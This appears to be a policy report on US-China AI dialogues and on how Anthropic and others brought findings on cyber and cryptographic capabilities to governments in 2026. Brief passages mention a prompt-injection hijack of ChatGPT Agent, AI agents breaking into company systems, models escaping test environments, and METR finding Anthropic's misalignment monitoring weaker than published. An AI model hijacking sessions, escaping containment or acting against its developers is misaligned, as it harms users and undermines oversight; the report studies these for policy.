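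The boundary is less clear in practice. A language model that drafts emails for a city council may also summarise intelligence for an army, and a finding about how often it invents facts applies to both uses. Diplomats could cite the panel's work on such general weaknesses, but they would have to judge for themselves how far it applies to a military version. The software that caused the alarm at Spiez was a civilian product for finding medicines, and the panel could presumably examine a case like that as long as nobody had used the software to make a weapon.

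## What do unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts achieve?

Official talks, such as the Geneva weapons talks, are called track 1, and diplomats there can agree only to what their governments allow. In a track 2 dialogue, experts from different states meet unofficially, and nothing they say commits their governments. A track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials, who take part in a private capacity. The Pugwash conferences were track 2 dialogues before the term existed, and American and Chinese specialists have used the same format to discuss military AI since 2019.

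### How a dialogue runs

A think tank or university on each side usually convenes the talks and picks its own team, and a foundation pays for them. The best-documented dialogue on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At Brookings' online event *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian of CISS recalled that people from Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a session on AI at a forum in July 2019. The first round took place that October.

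Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the funders as the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest founded. The teams meet in neutral countries, but met online during the pandemic. Most participants in such talks are academics, former officials or retired officers. Colin Kahl, for example, who has led the American team, ran the Pentagon's policy office until 2023. CISS draws on a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, who also meet among themselves between rounds.

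Many track 2 meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the teams agreed at the outset to stay out of public view and published nothing for a few years. He also said dinners and side conversations helped, because people who had already met in person found it easier to keep talking online.

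Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos. Meserole thought the most useful memos described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China will deploy military AI without understanding its faults, they have a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up, and Chinese planners may reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side's experts know about the faults weakens that reason, provided the other side's armed forces listen to their experts.

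The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side. This let players discuss an AI-enabled weapon going wrong without having to defend their own government. The American and Chinese teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what each feared most.

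Participants in track 2 talks commonly brief officials at home before and after a round, and Chinese scholars also write internal reports for their government. Outsiders rarely see these briefings and reports, so they can compare what a dialogue published with what governments later announced but cannot trace an idea from one to the other. R. David Edelman of MIT, a veteran of the Brookings team, sees distance from government as an advantage. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he said that track 2 lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome.

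### The other dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve more computer scientists than security specialists, and include people from outside the United States and China. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao from China. The group met in England in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Unlike the early Brookings rounds, each meeting produced a public statement. In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

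Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison tried to involve the two countries' presidents directly. Kissinger met Xi Jinping in Beijing in July 2023. That October he and Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Xi and Joe Biden should discuss AI at their coming summit and appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on track 2. On 15 November the two presidents endorsed official talks on AI but announced no such group. The article may have helped, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been working towards official talks for four years and can also claim credit.

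An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website, criticises track 2 talks on AI for relying on foreign policy and military people, with few technical experts or company representatives. Many of the security specialists at these talks know more about the armed forces than about AI models. The scientists, who hold their own meetings, can explain how a model might escape control but have little to do with armed forces.

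### Two glossaries

The most concrete product of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks is a pair of glossaries of AI terms. Brookings (2024) published definitions compiled by the American experts, CISS published the Chinese experts' definitions, and neither set is official. The first American terms appeared on 30 August 2024, nine more in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Xiao said the teams had been encouraged by a joint glossary of nuclear terms, which the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of discussion.

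The teams chose the later terms partly by exchanging proposals. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting of CISS, who worked on the terminology, said the purpose was to find out why the two sides define terms differently. The American glossary uses the definition of "meaningful human control" that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2015, so at least one academic paper has reached Chinese security experts.

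Some of the American definitions could cause the confusion they are meant to prevent. The glossary defines an existential risk as a risk of permanently harming at least 20 percent of the world's population, making at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, or both. AI safety researchers normally use the term for human extinction or an equally irreversible collapse, so a Chinese official who relied on the glossary would misunderstand them.

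It also has no entry for superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, which the teams disagreed about. At the 2025 event, Lu Chuanying of CISS said he did not expect current methods to lead to artificial general intelligence, while Xiao described a fierce debate about it within China. This gap became more important in 2026, when the two governments set up a dialogue on "super intelligence".

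### Did the talks prepare the 2024 nuclear statement?

In the spring of 2024, shortly before the first official talks, Brookings reported that the two teams agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle that November. Kahl noted this sequence with pride at the 2025 event but did not say that the teams' agreement had caused the leaders' statement. Forrest said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is wrong because the glossaries are separate and the teams had reached their nuclear understanding before they published any terms.

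The dates are consistent with the talks having influenced the statement, but the American half repeated a promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the Pentagon published while Kahl ran its policy office. On this point, government policy probably shaped the American team's position more than the reverse.

The talks' effect on Beijing is less clear. They may have helped Chinese officials see the statement as harmless, or shown the Americans that it was worth asking for. American officials had also been pressing for it directly for about two years. No public Chinese document credits the unofficial talks, and the people who say the talks mattered took part in them or paid for them. As with Pugwash, there is good evidence that the experts reached an understanding, but very little about what they then told their leaders. The talks probably made the statement somewhat easier to obtain,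 but the public evidence doesn't show that they were necessary.

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 are a reason not to claim much more for the unofficial ones. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and takes part in the unofficial dialogue, called the Geneva talks "shambolic". By his account, the governments had not prepared properly and arrived with different ideas of the agenda. By then the unofficial teams had been meeting for more than four years, partly to make official talks easier, and Brookings had just published a list of suggested topics. Unofficial contact continued after Geneva, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported on another track 2 meeting held soon afterwards in Thailand.

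### The official talks of 2026

China raised AI when Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea in October 2025, but there had been no follow-up by May 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). When the leaders met in Beijing that month, they agreed to start an official dialogue.

In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. A few days later Trump and Xi met at the White House, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that meeting. The Americans announced a communication channel for "Super Intelligence (SI)" incidents and an SI Dialogue, with another exchange by November.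 The Chinese wrote more loosely that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control.

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they don't limit either country's AI and include no means of enforcement or verification. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

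In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. If so, they discussed it before their own experts had jointly defined it.

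On 20 November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Because the agreement has no text, its scope depends on who describes it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers in its headline and summary to "major" military decisions and strikes. That narrower wording might not cover a drone that attacks a single vehicle, while Bessent's version would cover an AI system that sorts supply requests. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 nuclear statement was only one sentence, but both governments published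 it, and officials can still quote it to each other.

### What the experts proposed and what governments adopted

Two papers from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue contain proposals specific enough to compare with these results. In the first, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl replied to Sisson with eight suggestions and explained why a normal arms-control treaty would be hard to verify. An inspector cannot easily tell a drone that carries AI software from one that doesn't, or military software from civilian, and letting inspectors look closely enough to find out could expose secrets.

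The second paper, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, appeared about two weeks before the September summit. It pairs an American proposal by Melanie Sisson of Brookings with a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) summarises both. Sisson proposed that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never attack nuclear command systems autonomously or decide to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

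The paired authors disagree on how far to restrict the use of AI against nuclear command systems. Sisson's and Jiang's rules would both let a person order an AI-enabled attack on these systems, while Kahl's would forbid any use of AI to interfere with them.

| Proposal | Who made it | Nearest public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline or set procedures for military AI incidents | Jiang, Kahl | A channel for "SI incidents", with no published military role |
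| Exchange of testing methods for military AI | Kahl | Bessent expected an exchange on testing advanced models |
| Human authorisation before any weapon is used in routine military encounters | Kahl | Bessent's spoken account of a broader principle |
| Limits on AI attacks against nuclear command systems | Sisson, Jiang, Kahl | None |
| Shared definition of meaningful human control | Jiang | None |
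| Agreed list of failures and incidents, and definitions of dangerous actions | Kahl | None |
| Notice of military exercises that involve AI | Kahl | None |
| Protection of official channels against AI fakes | Kahl | None |

Governments took up the general and mostly civilian ideas and left the military ones. This was closer to what some Chinese participants had recommended. In the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao advises the two countries to build on existing principles instead of rushing into substantive military talks. Xiao's essay, written before the May summit, calls for better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Within six months, the two governments had announced the communication on incidents, and Bessent expected the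 discussion of safety testing.

Xiao may not deserve credit for both. American officials proposed the incident channel after a summer in which AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, and many other people had suggested something similar. The channel also lacks an agreed list of what counts as an incident, which specialists were best placed to supply. For example, an American duty officer might report a model that escaped its test environment, while a Chinese counterpart might not consider that an incident.

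The experts' military proposals also had no obvious recipient in Washington. Baptista and Chen note that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms-control department, while in the United States the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies each handle part of the subject. Bessent and He, who dealt with the incident channel, are economic officials, so a proposal about nuclear command systems would have had to reach them from another part of government.

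### The case against talking

A common complaint is that Chinese participants seldom speak freely. Most work for state universities or institutes, and a remark that departs from policy could damage their careers. At the 2025 event, a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI differed, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that the United States had published policies on the subject and that the Americans were still waiting for similar public statements from China. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao discusses American export controls and sanctions on Chinese firms, which Beijing regularly complains about in public.

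The complaint that participants are guarded is partly right, but they can still be informative. Sun writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic and that both countries should consider AI's possible benefits there. American supporters of the nuclear pledge hold much the same view. A planner in Washington would want to know that a well-connected Chinese scholar has published this view, even if he had permission to do so.

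Critics also worry that talks can replace action. A government under pressure to limit military AI can point to a dialogue and carry on as before, and the experts may help it by treating another round as progress. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, and neither government had publicly endorsed their September proposals. Edelman replies that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders to do that work. This is a fair defence of preparing ideas, but it doesn't answer the criticism that governments may find it more convenient to let experts keep preparing ideas than to act on them.

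Access can also become an end in itself. American scholars who want to be invited back have a reason not to embarrass their hosts, as does an institute that has raised money for a dialogue to report that it is going well. Almost everything known about the dialogue comes from its participants, including Edelman, who says that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake, and Hass, who admits that some meetings feel as if they make no progress. An outside evaluator could ask officials in both capitals what they received from the dialogue and whether they used it, although Beijing would be unlikely to cooperate.

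The hardest objection to answer is that Chinese officials may not answer a hotline in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen cite, doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Jiang wants a new hotline because automated cyberattacks could escalate faster than people can intervene. If Freeman is right, a new line would fail for the same reason as the old one unless Chinese leaders authorised someone in advance to answer it. Experts can propose such a rule and rehearse it in a game, but only the leadership can adopt it.

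## What happens when AI companies take their findings to governments?

A company that builds frontier models can take a result straight to officials before the public hears of it, whereas the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks could publish a proposal and hope that an official would take it up. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took results to officials several times in 2026. The US standards agency responded to one result with a calm public reply. Two months after another result, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its products.

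### Reports, briefings and joint tests

Companies publish some of their evidence themselves. They usually release a new model with a system card, which describes how they tested it and what it could do. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe and gives its reasons. The company picks the tests, writes the summary and decides what to leave out.

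In a private briefing, officials can ask about details the company left out of its published findings. They also get time to prepare before criminals or foreign governments learn of a new capability. But they still depend on what the company's staff know and choose to share.

Joint testing gives officials their own evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does it in Britain. Companies voluntarily give both institutions access to their models, sometimes before release and with some safeguards switched off, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards.

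Working with governments can lead to practical fixes without any change in the law. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI's staff had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick to mislead the model could have taken over the session about half the time. OpenAI repaired the holes within one working day.

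Nuclear weapons require a different arrangement because most people at an AI company are not allowed to see classified weapon designs, so they cannot tell whether a model's answer is close to a secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, has staff who can judge this. NNSA began examining Claude in 2024 and later drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic without revealing secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on a few hundred invented ones. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier had caught about 95 percent of the worrying examples with no false alarms. That figure is probably optimistic,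 because real conversations are less predictable than invented ones.

| | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Training data, unreleased models, records of use and failure | Classified weapons data, intelligence on attackers |
| Government testers | Some unreleased models, and the secrets needed to judge certain answers | Most training data and internal records |
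| The public | Released models with safeguards on, edited reports | Unreleased models, classified assessments, whatever the company cut |

An agency without its own testers has to take the company's word, as officials complained in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey.

### Mythos: from a warning to an export order

An accidental data leak first revealed Anthropic's Mythos models on 26 March 2026. Three days later, according to the small news site Claw Times, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" that year.

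On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In a blog post quoted by Defense One (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major browser and operating system.

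Outsiders could check very little of this. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic had not reported how many it had validated. Outsiders could examine, for example, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and that its developers had already repaired. An attacker could have used it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections.

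#### Who heard the warning, and who could test it

Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic also briefed NIST. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the briefings by saying "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

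Not every agency that knew about Mythos Preview could use it. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to the model, although some other agencies were using it. A June Defense One (2026) report on CISA's access quoted an official who said that the White House cyber office had not set clear parameters for the model's use. CISA was the agency best placed to warn hospitals and power companies, but for weeks after learning of the danger it had no way to measure it.

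Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, and gentic.news' *Claude Mythos Preview First to Pass AISI Cyber Evaluation* describes it as the first model to complete the institute's full cyber evaluation. The word "pass" could mislead a hurried official into thinking the model is safe, when completing a test of hacking ability shows that it could do harm.

The clearest official use of Anthropic's disclosures came from California. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), an April bulletin from the state's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, repeated what "Anthropic reports" about the jump in the model's abilities. It dated the preview 14 April, a week after the actual date. The bulletin shows how quickly a company's account of its own product can become government guidance.

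#### The June measures

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). The order came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, so a link is likely. But it also applied to other leading developers, and the timing alone cannot show how much Anthropic's disclosures influenced it.

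Ten days later, on 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular item without a general rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 altogether, probably because a company that sells a model over the internet can't quickly check every user's nationality.

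According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the order was the first to apply export controls on the transfer of technology to the mere use of a model. The legal questions were still open when the order ended. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 27 June that Lutnick had allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on both models three days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

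| 2026 | Step | Link to Anthropic's disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| April | Briefings for CISA, NIST and the Commerce Department | Anthropic gave the briefings |
| April | California's bulletin | Names the company as its source |
| 2 June | Executive order on AI | Inferred from timing |
| 12 June | Export-control letter | Unknown, because the government did not publish it |
| By 27 June | Partial return of Mythos 5 | Lutnick cites "diversion risks" and new commitments by Anthropic |
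| 30 June | End of the controls | Lutnick cites a new evaluation of "diversion risks" |

Outsiders know least about the most consequential document, the export controls directive. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said that the government had cited "national security authorities", which identifies a legal power but not the evidence. The later letters suggest that officials feared the models would reach the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick on the risks "now presented" by the two models, but he did not explain what had changed since 12 June.

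The order also covered different models from the one Anthropic had described in April. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had briefed several agencies that spring, but they may have had no say in the decision.

The April disclosures very likely made officials watch Anthropic's models more closely, but the public record does not show that they caused the June order. Other companies may still conclude that openness is risky, since Anthropic lost two products for nearly three weeks after publicly warning about its model's hacking skills. If companies expect openness to reduce their sales, they have a reason to brief fewer people and publish less. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*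 (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

### The lattice papers

Anthropic released its mathematical results in a more orderly way. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a future standard. The other worked only against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for protecting stored and transmitted data. Neither affected a system in use. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the company had consulted academics, sent advance copies to government and industry, and agreed the timing with HAWK's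 designers. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's competition. Wetmore's employer sells cryptographic products, but the article's conclusion that the competition worked as intended is reasonable.

The November results concerned standards that NIST had already adopted. A large quantum computer could break older systems such as RSA, so NIST has chosen replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy on graph paper, but extremely hard in the hundreds of dimensions these systems use, unless you have secret information. Their lattices are built from repeating algebraic blocks, which make the systems faster but give an attacker some structure to exploit.

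Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Rumours followed, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers, all by an internal Claude model. One proved that a quantum computer could in theory attack certain structured lattices much faster than previously known. The other three supported the security of lattice systems, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

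#### What the attack would cost

The new attack is "quasi-polynomial". For a fixed number of blocks, its running time grows roughly as n raised to the power log n, where n is the size of each block. With logarithms to base 2 and the constants left out:

- at n = 256, the formula gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴
- at n = 1,024, it gives 1,024¹⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰

Making the blocks four times larger therefore makes this attack about 2³⁶ times harder. An attack whose difficulty grew exponentially, as 2ⁿ, would become 2⁷⁶⁸ times harder. A designer who relied on larger blocks for extra safety would get much less than expected.

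The 2⁶⁴ figure is not an estimate of the work a real attack would take, because it omits constants that matter enormously in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, made such an estimate the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so they do not depend on the kind of scaling that the attack undermines most.

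Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This check establishes the theorem, but a minister wants to know whether bank transfers are safe. That depends on the resources needed to attack a particular system, so officials needed the panel's estimate as well as the proof.

CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack and could not tell whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. It still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they could support, and combine methods based on different mathematics. It asked NIST to standardise more alternatives, and AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how much effort they had put in. The request to AI companies matters for policy because policymakers can infer little about the strength of other systems from a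 list of successful attacks.

#### The replies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to the existing timetable, according to Woollacott's (2026) *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. On 3 December, NIST (2026) replied that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its new standards. It also urged organisations to move away from older cryptography faster.

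NIST's reply is unusually clear evidence that research reached officials, because the agency named the company and responded within three days. But NIST concluded that the standards should stay as they were. The papers also didn't start the move to new cryptography. An executive order in June had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

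### A secret discovery in the same week

On 2 December, between Anthropic's publication and NIST's reply, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch faster to the new standards. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA added that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not identify the cryptography.

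Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, explained that the NSA's warning was about a separate, valid discovery that Britain had learned of through classified channels, not about the lattice papers. Many readers had connected the warning with the papers. The day before Whitehouse's explanation, even Otto, who edits the specialist site CyberScoop, had presented it as a response to them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

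Experts then gave the public conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, called the matter "a big deal" and told people to assume that it affected RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who maintains widely used software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be fine for now. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects both reactions. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

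On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had consulted closely with the government on "what to disclose and when", and they did not name any algorithm. But they promised to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, which is probably the best public evidence of how seriously they take the problem.

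The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian argues that secrecy has left people planning an expensive upgrade on the basis of "breadcrumbs". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. A reader could easily take it as reassurance about everything.

The government has since moved to control the research as well. On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA had told AI companies to stop using their models to search for cryptographic weaknesses (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). The NSA was also considering rules for future work, such as security clearances for researchers and, according to Soghoian, a "first look" at their findings.

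### Two ways of presenting an alarming result

Sceptics could check the lattice papers by downloading the proofs and reading the panel's estimate of the resources the attack would need. For the claims about Mythos Preview, they had only a large round number, a few repaired examples and Anthropic's word. The lattice papers also came with a clear statement of what the attack could not do, which officials repeated. In April, officials had to work out the practical danger of Mythos Preview for themselves, and many had no access to the model.

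The comparison is a little unfair to the April announcement, because publishing thousands of unrepaired flaws would have helped criminals, while nobody can use an attack that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The secret December discovery raises the same difficulty as Mythos, and officials and companies have so far handled it with even less explanation.

Anthropic could still have borrowed part of the lattice approach in April. An outside panel could have promised secrecy, examined a random sample of the flaws, and published how many were real and how many were serious. If the panel had confirmed 95 of 100 randomly chosen flaws, for example, officials would have had an independent figure and good reason to believe that most of the thousands of flaws were real.

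Early sharing has drawbacks too. Reviewers had the lattice drafts for two weeks before publication, and by the final weekend people were speculating that an AI company could break widely used encryption (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). A shorter review would have left less time for rumours, but also less time for the panel to estimate the cost.

### Who gains from the alarm?

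Companies have the best evidence about their models, and they profit from some interpretations of it. When a company warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking, customers also learn that the model is very good at finding flaws in software. A company that reports the risk is acceptable can keep selling the model.

The sharpest critics call this "regulatory capture", when an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests, for example by making entry too expensive for smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026) reported that Sacks had again used the phrase "regulatory capture", this time for a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models.

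Some evidence supports the critics' description of companies' access. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI companies were giving Senate staff comments on the text of a safety bill that the public could not read. Advocacy groups were also commenting on the draft, but they had no unreleased models to show the staff. The same week, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that "We intend to use it." He cited the company's own models and research to argue for national regulation.

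Amodei had answered Sacks in October 2025. He noted that Anthropic had supported a Californian safety law that exempts smaller developers from its main duties, and argued that the company would gain little from harming start-ups because many of its customers are start-ups. The events of June 2026 support his case, since a company that had captured its regulator would be unlikely to have lost two products to an order it did not want. They do not settle the matter, because a company can fail to control one department and still write much of a bill in Congress. It can also sincerely believe a warning that helps its business.

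Officials do not need to decide whether a company is sincere if they can check its claim. Anthropic's motives, for example, have no bearing on whether the lattice theorem is true. They matter much more when the company reports that its monitoring of its own models is good enough, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

Governments that receive these findings have interests of their own. The NSA protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, and unrepaired flaws can help it do so. This gives it a conflict of interest when judging what the public should be told. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the flaws that the companies found, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

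### METR's reviews

One partial remedy is to let outsiders see what the company will not publish. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has had this access for several of Anthropic's risk reports.

In part of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the chance of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It gave METR additional material that the public did not see. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. This objection to the argument does not mean that METR found the risk high.

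In October METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

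As that last remark shows, the main value of such a review is that it tells officials whether the missing pages are reassuring or alarming, which they could not otherwise know. METR could not publish the examples, but it could tell readers that they made the company look worse.

The limits of voluntary disclosure became clearer on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but a company trying to protect a commercial lead would say the same.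 Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic can see. METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. A government institute with a legal right to the same records would not depend on the company's goodwill, but CAISI and AISI have also relied mostly on companies' agreement.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

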